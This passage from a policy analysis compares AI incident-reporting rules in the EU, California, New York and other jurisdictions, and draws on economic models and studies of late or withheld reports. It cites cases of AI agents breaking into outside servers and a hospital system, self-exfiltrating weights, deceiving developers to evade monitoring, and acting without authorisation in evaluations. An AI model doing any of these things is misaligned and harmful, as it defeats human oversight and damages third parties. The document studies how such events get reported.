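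A company can breach a reporting duty that has no stated period, since few judges would accept six months of silence about a death as "without undue delay". But the AI Office would have to argue each case on its facts, and a developer could usually point to an unfinished investigation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* overstates this difficulty when it argues that such a duty has no point at which a company can breach it.

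The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the missing numbers. It is a voluntary document that developers can sign and then follow to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists its deadlines for the initial report:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes theft of model weights and cyberattacks;
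- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Three of these periods come from Article 73, while the 5-day period for cybersecurity breaches is new. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. This avoids the argument about awareness under Article 73, because a developer can know its model was involved long before it can prove what the model caused.

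After the initial report, the developer sends the AI Office an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The final report has no fixed date because its deadline depends on when the developer considers the incident resolved. If a developer restores a safeguard within a week but needs three months to understand why its model got past it, the developer and the AI Office could disagree about when the 60 days began.

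A developer may combine several similar incidents in one set of reports if it meets the deadlines for the earliest incident. This suits AI failures that recur across many copies of a model, and it would spare the AI Office from reading near-identical reports. The Commission's template has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which act legal would have expected it to include. Without that field, readers may struggle to tell an early guess from a finding.

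The Code does not bind developers that have not signed it, such as Meta, which refused to sign in July 2025. The Commission can fine signatories only for breaching the Act, not for missing the Code's 5-day deadline itself. But the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and a developer that took three weeks to file a report due in five days would struggle to explain why that was not "undue delay".

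### The dispute over "serious incident"

Article 55 covers general-purpose models, but its definition of a serious incident comes from a part of the Act that lawmakers wrote for AI systems. A model is essentially a set of trained numerical weights, while a system is a setup that people can use. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* recounts that the Act originally covered only systems with a specific purpose. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 but did not change the definition, which still refers to "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system".

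On a narrow reading, a developer has to report only if its model leads to one of the four listed outcomes. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's servers and copies its passwords. Nobody has died, the company does not run critical infrastructure, and no breach of fundamental rights is apparent. The remaining outcome is "serious harm to property", but property here seems to mean physical objects, so the developer would have no duty to report the break-in. OpenAI would likewise have had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but it did so anyway.

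The narrow reading of the definition has some legal support. EU law requires a penalty to have a clear legal basis, so a company could fairly object to a fine for withholding something the definition does not mention.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, prefers a "purposive" reading, which interprets the words in light of the duty's purpose. Developers can see dangers in their models that the AI Office cannot, and incident reports are meant to inform the Office of them. A definition that left out most cyberattacks would defeat that purpose. The EU's Court of Justice interprets laws by their objectives and context as well as their wording.

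LawAI can cite the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Like the Code, these guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but LawAI considers them the most authoritative interpretation available until a court rules.

The phrase "related to the model" could still mean only attacks on the model. LawAI replies that the model can also be the attacker, because the Commission's examples include self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. This argument is weaker for a model that breaks into a third party's servers, since self-exfiltration breaches the developer's own security. The Code supports the broader reading more strongly, because it requires a report whenever a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a serious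 cybersecurity breach and does not specify whose systems the breach must affect. A signatory that relied on the narrow reading would be breaking its commitment under the Code, however a court interpreted the Act.

The Act mainly covers models that a developer has placed on the EU market, and it is unclear whether it applies to models still in development or used only inside the company. OpenAI attributed most of the Hugging Face breach to an internal model that it did not intend to release. However, agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released Sol to the public during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that "relevant information" therefore had to include the internal model's role. Some lawyers go further, arguing that the Act's duties apply throughout the development of any model intended for sale in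 the EU, although the AI Office can enforce them only after the model's launch.

Even on this generous view, the Act may not cover an incident that involves only a model that is never released. This gap is serious because developers tend to run their most dangerous tests on new models before release, often with some safeguards switched off.

The *Mapping* survey explains that the Code defines near misses but does not treat them as incidents to report. A developer has to tell the AI Office about a near miss only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event materially undermines its case for the model's safety, and it does so by updating its safety documents. The developer therefore judges for itself whether a near miss meets this condition.

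LawAI wants the AI Office to amend its guidelines to clearly cover attacks by models and near misses that reveal a material increase in systemic risk. It also wants to extend reporting to internal models whose actions have a substantial impact in the EU, but doubts that the current Act allows this. It suggests rewarding companies that report. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not protect a company from sanctions. Aviation has such protection, and the AI Office could offer a weaker version by promising to treat companies as acting in good faith if they report everything.

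The AI Office may soon have to choose between the two readings. In the autumn, it began examining incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, in what Euronews called the first test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered them (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission then asked both companies how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It would hardly have needed to ask how many there were if the companies had reported every incident. Formal investigations could open as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

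### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police.

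The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
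- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Unlike the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 clearly covers models that a company uses only internally, and reports must state whether the incident involved internal use. But SB 53 defines reportable incidents much more narrowly. It leaves out disruptions of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, which are reportable under the AI Act even if nobody is hurt.

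Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal through which both developers and the public can submit reports. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also use the portal to submit quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Reports are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The public will see only an annual summary that combines the reports and removes names.

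Only large developers face fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation and which the state attorney general must seek in court. The EU's maximum fine grows with the size of the company. At 3% of annual sales, it would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in sales.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred. If the state applies the law that way, a developer could delay its report by taking longer to decide whether an incident occurred, as a listed company can under the SEC's rule. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

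Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is similar to California's law and takes effect on the same day as New York's. It adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First report | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (little effect before December 2027) | Provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, or immediately once a causal link is likely | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | National penalties, or 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, where the AI Office enforces |
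| AI Act, Article 55 | Not stated | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Cal OES, or a suitable authority for imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
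| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer determines that an incident occurred, according to the governor's office | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |

In the invented hospital case, the deadlines under these rules can differ by weeks. By day 3 the developer knew that its agent had got into the hospital's system and changed settings. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory of the Code would have to report it by day 8. In California, the developer would have nothing to report until day 52, when it learned that a patient who had missed an appointment was in intensive care. Even then it could dispute that its loss of control had "caused" the injury. If it accepted that the loss of control was the cause, it would have until day 67 to report, or until day 53 if the incident still posed an imminent risk to someone's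 life.

New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's. But if New York applied it only after an injury, the report would be due on day 55, almost seven weeks after the European report.

### Proposals to change the American rules

Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 directs California's Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and recommend amendments, including an updated definition of a critical safety incident that covers losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. The order itself does not change what developers must report, because that requires legislation.

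In its recommendations responding to the order, the Institute for Law & AI identifies three defects in SB 53. The reporting thresholds are too high or too uncertain. A developer would not have to report a foreign government's theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt. Developers must report deception by a model even if nobody was hurt, but only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which they cannot judge with confidence.

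The reports also contain too little information. A developer need only give the incident's date, explain why the law covers it, describe it in a "short and plain" statement and note any internal use. SB 53 does not authorise Cal OES to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The quarterly summaries may contain more, but they cover only the assessments that a developer chooses to make, so a developer can limit what Cal OES learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly.

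The third defect is California's limits on sharing reports. Cal OES and the attorney general may share a report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but they may not share it with other developers exposed to the same failure. It is unclear whether they may share it with other states. The AI Act is more open, since the AI Office can choose to share information with American regulators.

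LawAI first recommends basing the definition on events that developers can observe. A developer would have to report damage to critical infrastructure, theft of unreleased weights, a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, and any circumvention of the developer's controls by a model, even if the event harmed nobody. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look.

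An observable event is a better trigger than a prediction about catastrophe and, like the date of a ransom payment, is easier to prove. But "circumvention of controls" could produce many reports. The *Mapping* survey notes that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people in only ten evaluation runs, and a large developer runs far more tests. California would need a way to distinguish an agent that read a forbidden file from one that attacked a hospital, and LawAI's list does not provide one.

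Several other amendments are meant to keep the law from becoming outdated. Cal OES could add categories of incident by regulation. The reporting duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training, instead of only those trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI expects more efficient training methods to produce models that fall below this threshold but are more capable than today's best. Public data do not show whether the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was above the threshold.

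LawAI's proposal would also require developers to report near misses and anything else they consider materially important to public safety, public health or national security. Cal OES could compel records and testimony, work with outside experts to examine the systems involved, and publish its findings. It could also confidentially warn developers with the same vulnerability. Quarterly risk reports would replace the current summaries, and developers would have 24 hours to tell Cal OES if a risk substantially exceeded the level they last reported.

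None of these amendments shortens the 15-day deadline for incidents. This order of priorities is sensible because a shorter deadline would not affect incidents that never trigger a report.

The White House demanded in October 2026 that developers disclose such incidents immediately. The demand does not have the force of a statute, and only Congress could create a general federal duty to disclose them, with a deadline and fines.

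### Twenty other jurisdictions

Most governments have no rule for AI incidents. The *Mapping* survey examined general-purpose AI rules in 20 jurisdictions that do not host a frontier developer, counting the EU as one and excluding the United States and China. As of 30 July 2026, it had found 27 provisions on incident reporting and 78 confirmed absences of such a provision.

Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Two of these, France and Germany, are covered by EU law. The other eight are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. A government can be active on AI and still do little about incident reporting. Australia has 45 provisions across the four areas the survey covers and the United Kingdom has 44, but each has only two on incident reporting.

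The 27 provisions are also weak as a group, because 19 of them state no consequence for failing to report. The survey checked each one for a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. Only three give both a deadline and a consequence: Article 73, the new EU rule that requires some of the same reports to go to the AI Office, and a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report failures of generative AI to another state body.

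Some countries have adapted older reporting systems instead. India's cybersecurity agency requires cyber incidents to be reported within six hours, and its guidelines now mention attacks that use AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial firms to file a report when they suspect that someone has used generative AI or deepfakes. Both systems apply more readily to firms harmed by AI than to the company that built the model. Korea has binding obligations for developers of general-purpose AI, but its AI law creates no channel for reporting incidents. A proposed notice that might partly fill this gap was open for consultation in the summer of 2026.

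The survey found no binding duty outside the EU for providers to report serious AI incidents. It lists three such duties as in force within the EU, but two apply only to high-risk systems and will cover little before December 2027. Until then, only the third, Article 55, is likely to produce reports, and it has no fixed deadline.

The survey also found no body responsible for combining reports from different companies in any of the 20 jurisdictions. Each provider, deployer or public body reports on what it controls. A drug regulator can notice when patients of unconnected doctors suffer the same reaction, but no authority would be responsible for noticing if three developers' models failed in the same way.

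## What economic models and experiments predict

Economists treat the decision to report an incident as a choice between a guaranteed loss and the risk of a usually larger one. Reporting brings losses such as legal fees, bad publicity or a reduced fine, while silence brings a loss only if somebody finds out. Three models apply this reasoning to offenders who confess, companies that suffer security breaches, and banks that suspect their customers. None of the models includes a deadline, so they are more useful for predicting whether a company will report at all than for choosing between 72 hours and 15 days. Experiments on how people pass on bad news fill a small part of that gap.

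### When an offender reports itself

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked when somebody who has caused harm will admit it. In their basic model, an authority examines people at random with probability *p* and fines the guilty an amount *s*. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller amount, *r*, and escapes examination. People care only about their average loss, so an offender confesses if

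*r* ≤ *ps*.

If the fine for not reporting an incident is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 30%, not reporting costs a company $300,000 on average. The company will report if reporting costs no more than that.

The authority does best to set *r* equal to *ps*. Offenders then face the same expected penalty as they would without the option to confess, so the law deters just as much harm. But the authority no longer has to examine those who come forward. The result also holds for accidents that a company can make less likely but cannot rule out, such as chemical leaks and most AI incidents.

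If examinations fail to detect a guilty company 40% of the time, the average cost of silence in the example falls from $300,000 to $180,000, and the authority must make reporting cheaper to match. Deleted logs also lower the cost of silence, because they make guilt harder to detect. In the invented hospital case, two of the four earlier escapes had left no detailed logs, so a developer that kept quiet about them would have risked very little.

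The discount for confessing is *s* − *r*, which equals *s*(1 − *p*), so it should be largest when the authority was least likely to catch the offender. Kaplow and Shavell apply this to crimes that the police already know about. Someone who confesses immediately, when the police have little evidence, should get a larger reduction than someone who confesses after the police have built a case. An AI law could copy this by reducing penalties most for developers that report an incident before a victim or journalist does. A fixed deadline does not reward speed, because a report on day 1 and a report on day 15 both comply.

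A company might also report a minor incident to hide a worse one. In Kaplow and Shavell's model with several levels of harm, the authority should examine those who report nothing most often, those who report minor harm less often, and those who report the worst harm not at all, since they have nothing left to hide. An AI regulator could hardly skip examining the worst incidents, because it has the most to learn from them. In AI, a report also usually starts an inquiry, and the cost of answering it is part of *r*, so companies have more reason to stay silent than they do in the model.

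Reports also cost the authority money to process. If an examination has probability *p* and costs *c*, and handling a confession costs *d*, self-reporting saves money only when *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*. With a 10% chance of a $90,000 examination, handling a confession would have to cost less than $10,000.

Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people still stay silent. The discount may be too small. Offenders may underestimate the risk of being caught or not realise that they have broken a rule, like a firm that does not know a chemical it uses is regulated. Or they may correctly believe that nobody is likely to find out. The last reason fits a developer whose agent misbehaves inside the company's own network, where there is no outside victim to complain.

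### Audits and breach reports

In *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2016) modelled laws that require companies to report security breaches to an authority. They wrote a 2015 workshop version, which contains the full derivation, with the EU directive that preceded NIS2 in mind.

The model has two identical firms, and a breach at one can spread to the other. Each firm decides how much to spend on security. It detects most of its own breaches, missing 20% in the paper's illustrations, and decides whether to report the ones it detects. The authority uses a report to warn the other firm. The reporting firm gains nothing from that warning but bears a disclosure cost, *q*, which includes paperwork and damage to its reputation.

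Left alone, the firm therefore stays silent. To change its mind, the authority audits firms at random with probability *a*. An audit always finds an unreported breach, and the firm then pays a sanction, *S*, on top of the disclosure cost it was trying to avoid. The firm reports if *q* ≤ *a*(*q* + *S*), or equivalently if

*a* ≥ *q* / (*q* + *S*).

In this model, only audits can reveal an unreported breach, so without them *a* is zero and no sanction is large enough to induce a report.

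The condition shows how much the size of the fine matters in AI law. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost business and legal fees. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million, the developer would report only if the chance of discovery were at least 95%. Under the EU's maximum, which is $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, a chance of just over 3% would be enough. California could also lower the cost of disclosure, for example by keeping reports confidential. If that reduced the cost to $1 million, the necessary chance of discovery would fall to 50%.

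These figures make California's law look somewhat weaker than it is. A developer caught hiding an incident would lose more than the fine, since customers and regulators would trust its other safety claims less.

An audit in the model cannot distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so the authority has to punish both or neither. Higher sanctions would let it carry out fewer audits but would also punish honest mistakes more harshly. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a companion model in which reporting duties lead firms to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some ways of enforcing the duty shift spending back towards prevention.

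Records can show whether a company concealed a breach or failed to detect it, a distinction that the model rules out. If an auditor finds a message in which an engineer describes the breach on day 0, the company cannot claim that it did not know. The GDPR's requirement to keep an internal register of all breaches serves a similar purpose. AI developers may also have more room to improve their detection than the firms in the model, since several found earlier incidents only after the break-in at Hugging Face prompted them to look.

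In Laube and Böhme's model, the authority must audit half of all firms if the disclosure cost equals the sanction. They apply this to Germany, which had 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012 and so would have needed at least 40,000 audits per period.

They conclude that such laws benefit society when breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure places little burden on firms, detection is reliable, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful warnings. They had no evidence that authorities were good at this. California's law would do badly on the last condition because it bans sharing reports with other developers. In the model, a report that never reaches the other firm has no benefit to offset the burden of disclosure.

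### When higher fines produce worse information

Both models leave out over-reporting. Laube and Böhme assume that nobody reports a breach that did not happen, and suggest over-reporting as an extension. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), Takáts studied over-reporting by banks, which the law requires to tell the government about payments that might be money laundering.

In a 2006 working version of the paper, a bank can pay to check a transaction. The check shows either a suspicious or an ordinary pattern, but it is sometimes wrong. The bank decides whether to file a report at a cost of *c*. The government sees only whether the bank filed, and uses this to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank *F* if it later proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering, but it never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

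Let *u* be the probability that an ordinary-looking payment is in fact laundering, and *I* the probability that the government uncovers the truth about a payment nobody reported. The bank will report even ordinary-looking payments once

*F* > *c* / (*uI*).

For instance, if a report costs $500, one ordinary-looking payment in 200 is laundering, and the government uncovers 10% of unreported cases, the threshold is $1 million. The bank files only when it suspects laundering if the amount is below that threshold, and files on everything if it is above.

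Very low fines do not work either, because the bank then saves money by not checking. Takáts finds that a middle range of fines can produce the best result, in which the bank checks every payment and reports only the suspicious ones. If fines rise above that range, prosecutions fall to the level expected with no reports. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank still pays to check payments and file reports.

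The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm leads the government to investigate more unreported payments, which raises *I* and lowers the fine at which banks start to report everything. Lawmakers alarmed by a new danger tend to increase both investigations and fines, and Takáts argues that the United States made this mistake after the September 2001 attacks.

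To discourage pointless reports, Takáts proposes lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the industry as a whole. Lowering *c*, the cost of filing a report, encourages pointless reports. An AI developer that used its own models to draft incident reports could bring *c* close to zero.

Takáts cites US figures showing that reports of suspicious activity kept growing while prosecutions declined after 1999. But more enforcement does not always lower the quality of reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

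A hypothetical example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose AI developers have 1,000 unusual events in a year, of which 20 are serious. Under a mild rule, they report 100 events, including 18 of the serious ones. Under a harsher rule, they report 800, including all 20. The regulator has staff to investigate only 100 reports and chooses them at random. It would investigate all 18 reported serious events under the mild rule, but an average of 2.5 under the harsher one.

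| Rule | Reports | Serious events reported | Serious events found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 18 | 18 |
| Harsh | 800 | 20 | 2.5 on average |
| No reports; regulator picks from all 1,000 events | 0 | 0 | 2 on average |

Under the harsh rule, the regulator receives 700 more reports, but they cover only two more serious events. It does little better than if it had picked events without any reports, and it has about a 7% chance of finding no serious events. It would have to investigate 720 reports to find 18 serious events on average.

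This result depends on the regulator picking reports at random to investigate. Suppose each report includes enough detail for a quick first reading to flag 90% of the serious events and 10% of the others. Under the harsh rule, the regulator would flag 96 reports, 18 of them serious, and could investigate them all. It would find as many serious events as under the mild rule and would still have the other two on file if they turned out to matter later. So the danger of over-reporting depends less on the number of reports than on whether the regulator can sort them quickly. The regulator could do much of this sorting with a form that records whether the agent is still running, whether it reached an outside system and whether anyone was hurt.

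### How much a company knows by the deadline

Deadlines also affect what a report contains. Suppose, in another invented example, that the probability that a developer knows the cause of an incident by day *t* is

1 − exp(−*t*/20).

This means the developer has about a 5% chance each day of finding the cause if it has not already, and takes 20 days on average to find it. The chance that it knows the cause is 14% by day 3, 53% by day 15 and 95% by day 60. The table applies these figures to 100 incidents.

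| Rule | When the authority first hears | Causes it has learned |
|---|---|---|
| One report on day 3 | Day 3 | 14 |
| One report on day 15 | Day 15 | 53 |
| One report on day 60 | Day 60 | 95 |
| Reports on days 3, 15 and 60 | Day 3 | 14 by day 3, 53 by day 15, 95 by day 60 |

With a single report, the authority must choose between hearing of incidents sooner and learning more of their causes. Moving the deadline from day 60 to day 3 gives it 57 more days to warn people, but it never learns 81 of the causes it would have learned by day 60. Staged reports remove most of this conflict, because the authority hears of every incident on day 3 and still learns 95 causes. The middle report doesn't increase the number of causes the authority eventually learns, but it delivers 39 of them 45 days sooner, which could help other developers with the same flaw.

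Staged reports have this advantage only if developers must file the later ones, and California does not require them to. Under the 15-day deadline, the authority would never learn 47 of the 100 causes if no developer there amended its report.

The example leaves out two ways a deadline can change the investigation. An early deadline might make a company investigate faster, in which case the figures for day 3 and day 15 are too low. It might also encourage the premature explanations that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. If the form requires a cause on day 3, 86 out of 100 developers would have to guess. Including a "cause unknown" option avoids this.

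An early notice also makes it harder to hide further details of the incident. Once notified, the authority knows which system to ask about, so it is much more likely to discover anything the developer leaves out (the probability *a* in Laube and Böhme's condition). The developer has also already taken some of the losses that come with disclosure. Both changes give it more reason to file a full follow-up report, although it may still want to hide a cause that would expose it to a large lawsuit.

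### Why employees keep bad news from their managers

The models treat a company as one person who knows what happened. But an engineer often knows first and has to tell a manager, and people are reluctant to deliver bad news, a tendency psychologists call the mum effect.

Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, tested whether urgency and blame affect people's willingness to report bad news. Park's 2007 doctoral dissertation, *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, details an earlier version of the study. The researchers recruited 192 undergraduates at a university in the southeastern United States and analyzed responses from 159, after excluding those who failed comprehension checks on the scenario or did not finish the questionnaire. Their average age was 22.8 years.

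Each student read a short story and imagined being on a team building software for an important customer. One of the software's two main modules had a serious fault. In half the stories an outside vendor had built that module, and in the other half the student was responsible for it. The researchers also set the delivery date either one month away, which made the fault urgent, or 12 months away. The students then rated how willing they would be to tell their boss about the fault, on a scale from 1 to 7.

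Students were more willing to report a problem when the vendor was at fault. Urgency had only an indirect effect. Students who saw the problem as urgent were more likely to think that somebody should report it and that the duty was theirs, and those beliefs made them more willing to report it.

In the 2007 version, the direct link between a vendor's fault and willingness to report had a standardised coefficient of 0.16, or about 0.26 in total with the indirect route included. The total for urgency was about 0.12, so a student who found the problem one standard deviation more urgent was only about an eighth of a standard deviation more willing to report it. The link between feeling personally responsible for reporting and being willing to report was stronger, at 0.49. The full statistical model explained 32% of the variation in willingness.

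This is weak evidence about legal deadlines. The students were told that they could still fix the fault before delivery if they spoke up soon, whereas a 72-hour deadline creates urgency through the threat of a fine on the company. The students also only said what they would do, and they would have been reporting to a boss, not an authority. The finding about blame probably applies better to AI. A developer usually has no outsider to blame, so its engineers are in the position of the students who were responsible for the broken module, who were less willing to speak up.

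People's stated intentions can be much more honest than their behavior. In another experiment in Park's dissertation, participants read about a software bug that could ruin the customers who used it. In the scenario, their company had fired people for reporting such news, and nobody would find out if they kept quiet. They still rated their willingness to report at about 5.5 out of 7 on average. Their willingness had a correlation of 0.57 with how much harm they thought the bug would do to the public.

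In an experiment with real money at stake, many people hid their mistakes. Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026), in *The Honesty Penalty*, put participants into teams of one manager and two workers. The workers did a task, learned privately whether they had made a mistake, and chose whether to admit it. The manager then picked either an ambitious project, which would fail if anybody had made a mistake, or a safer one that paid less. Admitting a mistake therefore helped the whole team, including the worker who admitted it. After seeing the result, the manager could reduce each worker's pay.

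Workers hid 34% of their mistakes in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the first, managers also took more money from a worker who admitted a mistake than from one who concealed it. This "honesty penalty" gave each worker a reason to stay quiet and hope that the other would confess.

But the deductions were too small to explain why workers did not disclose their mistakes. Sloof and colleagues suggest that workers also wanted to protect their image. Keeping the same team together for several rounds made no difference to disclosure, so managers did not build a reputation for leniency that led workers to disclose more. Larger potential losses did not reduce disclosure in the paid experiments either, although the researchers had predicted they would. In a separate study with hypothetical workers, managers did assign more blame when a mistake cost more.

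Sloof and colleagues conclude that organisations cannot let each manager decide how to treat honest employees and need rules that protect people who report errors. They cite a survey in which more than a quarter of US construction workers said they had failed to disclose an injury, and fear of the consequences was a main reason. They also cite the review panel set up after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed many workers in 2005. The panel found that employees had kept quiet about incidents and near misses because they feared blame or retaliation.

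Early signs of an AI failure are usually unclear. In research described by Georgia Tech, employees were least likely to speak up about ambiguous threats, because they were mentally overloaded and relied on their managers to judge whether something was wrong. The research drew on interviews, field studies and experiments with more than 1,400 participants. An engineer who sees odd network traffic during a test faces the same kind of ambiguity. If the legal deadline starts only when the company "determines" that an incident has occurred, the engineer's silence also delays the deadline. This is a further reason to prefer triggers based on observable events, such as an agent connecting to an outside address.

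### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

In both the models and the experiments, people report less when reporting brings a penalty. In the models, a large enough expected fine for the company always produces a report, but people in the laboratory hid mistakes even when confessing would have earned them more. A fine on a developer may therefore have little effect on an engineer who is worried about looking incompetent. The company can respond to the fine by giving its staff an incentive to report, for example by promising not to punish those who raise alarms, but none of the three models includes that step.

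Because there are few frontier AI developers, auditing them is far more practical than Laube and Böhme's German example suggests. Covering half of German firms would take 40,000 audits, whereas a regulator with a modest staff could audit every large AI developer each year. But their model assumes that an audit finds every unreported breach. A developer may run many thousands of tests, and an auditor who reads a random 1% of the logs has only a 1% chance of seeing the log of the one test in which an agent escaped. Developers are deterred from concealing an incident by the chance that somebody will discover that particular incident, which can remain low even if auditors visit every company.

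Inspecting every company may still be the best policy. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the maximum fine is at least as large as the harm, in order to exclude cases in which it is best to examine everyone who has not reported. That assumption clearly fails in California, where one kind of reportable incident involves more than $1 billion in damage and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. When fines are so small compared with the harm, and there are few companies to examine, the usual economic argument for occasional inspections and large fines is much weaker.

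Confidentiality is also harder to provide in a small industry. A bank's report is one among hundreds of thousands, but if a government summary described an agent that had attacked a well-known software platform, many readers could guess which developer was involved. Removing names from reports would therefore protect AI developers less than it protects banks or airline pilots.

The assumptions behind Takáts's warning about over-reporting fit AI less well than banking. In his model, the government learns only that the bank filed a report. A regulator that receives reports from a few developers can ask for logs, call the engineers and compare the event with earlier ones. Each report may also attract an investigation, which gives developers a reason beyond the burden of filing not to over-report, much as the reporting fee Takáts recommends would.

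The danger would grow if lawmakers required developers to report every near miss. At the rate the UK's AI Security Institute observed, a developer that ran 10,000 similar tests could expect about 19,000 unauthorised actions. A regulator could not investigate each one, but it could ask for immediate reports only when an agent reached a real outside system, and for monthly counts of the rest.

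## What filing records show about late and uninformative reports

Regulators record when each report arrives, so researchers can count how many miss a deadline. The two largest counts cover 1.6 million reports about drugs and 4.4 million about medical devices. In both, most reports were on time, but many of the late ones were months late. Both counts also rely on the filing company to state the date from which its deadline is measured.

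### Late reports about drugs

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events*, examined reports that drug makers sent to the FDA between January 2004 and June 2014. They counted only first reports subject to the 15-day deadline for serious and unexpected reactions. Of these, 160,383 (9.94%) were late, and 40,464 of the late reports involved a death, according to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015).

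Drug companies were slower to report deaths than other reactions. According to Andrews (2015), *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, they took between 16 and 90 days to forward 6.4% of reports involving a death and 5.2% of the rest, and more than 90 days to forward almost 6% of reports involving a death and 4% of the rest. The total gap is only about three percentage points. MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events* explains that it remained after the researchers allowed for the patient's age, sex and weight, other prescriptions, who had told the company, and whether the report was on paper.

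Ma and colleagues suggest that companies may spend longer checking reports of deaths. But the rule allows no extra time for this, and the FDA does not ask companies to decide whether the drug was responsible. Checking is a poor explanation for a delay of more than three months. The pattern fits the economic models, in which companies report less when reporting costs them more, because a death exposes a company to larger lawsuits than a rash does, although the filings don't show why companies reported late.

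The true share of late reports is probably higher, because a company can classify a reaction as not serious, which removes it from the sample, or enter a later date of receipt. The FDA has sent warning letters about both practices.

The researchers' simplest remedy is for patients and doctors to report directly to the FDA. In 2013, the FDA received only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports this way.

### Late reports about medical devices

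American medical device makers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one. Alexander Everhart and colleagues checked 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, comparing the date each manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* states that 71% of the reports arrived within 30 days, 4.5% took 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% took longer.

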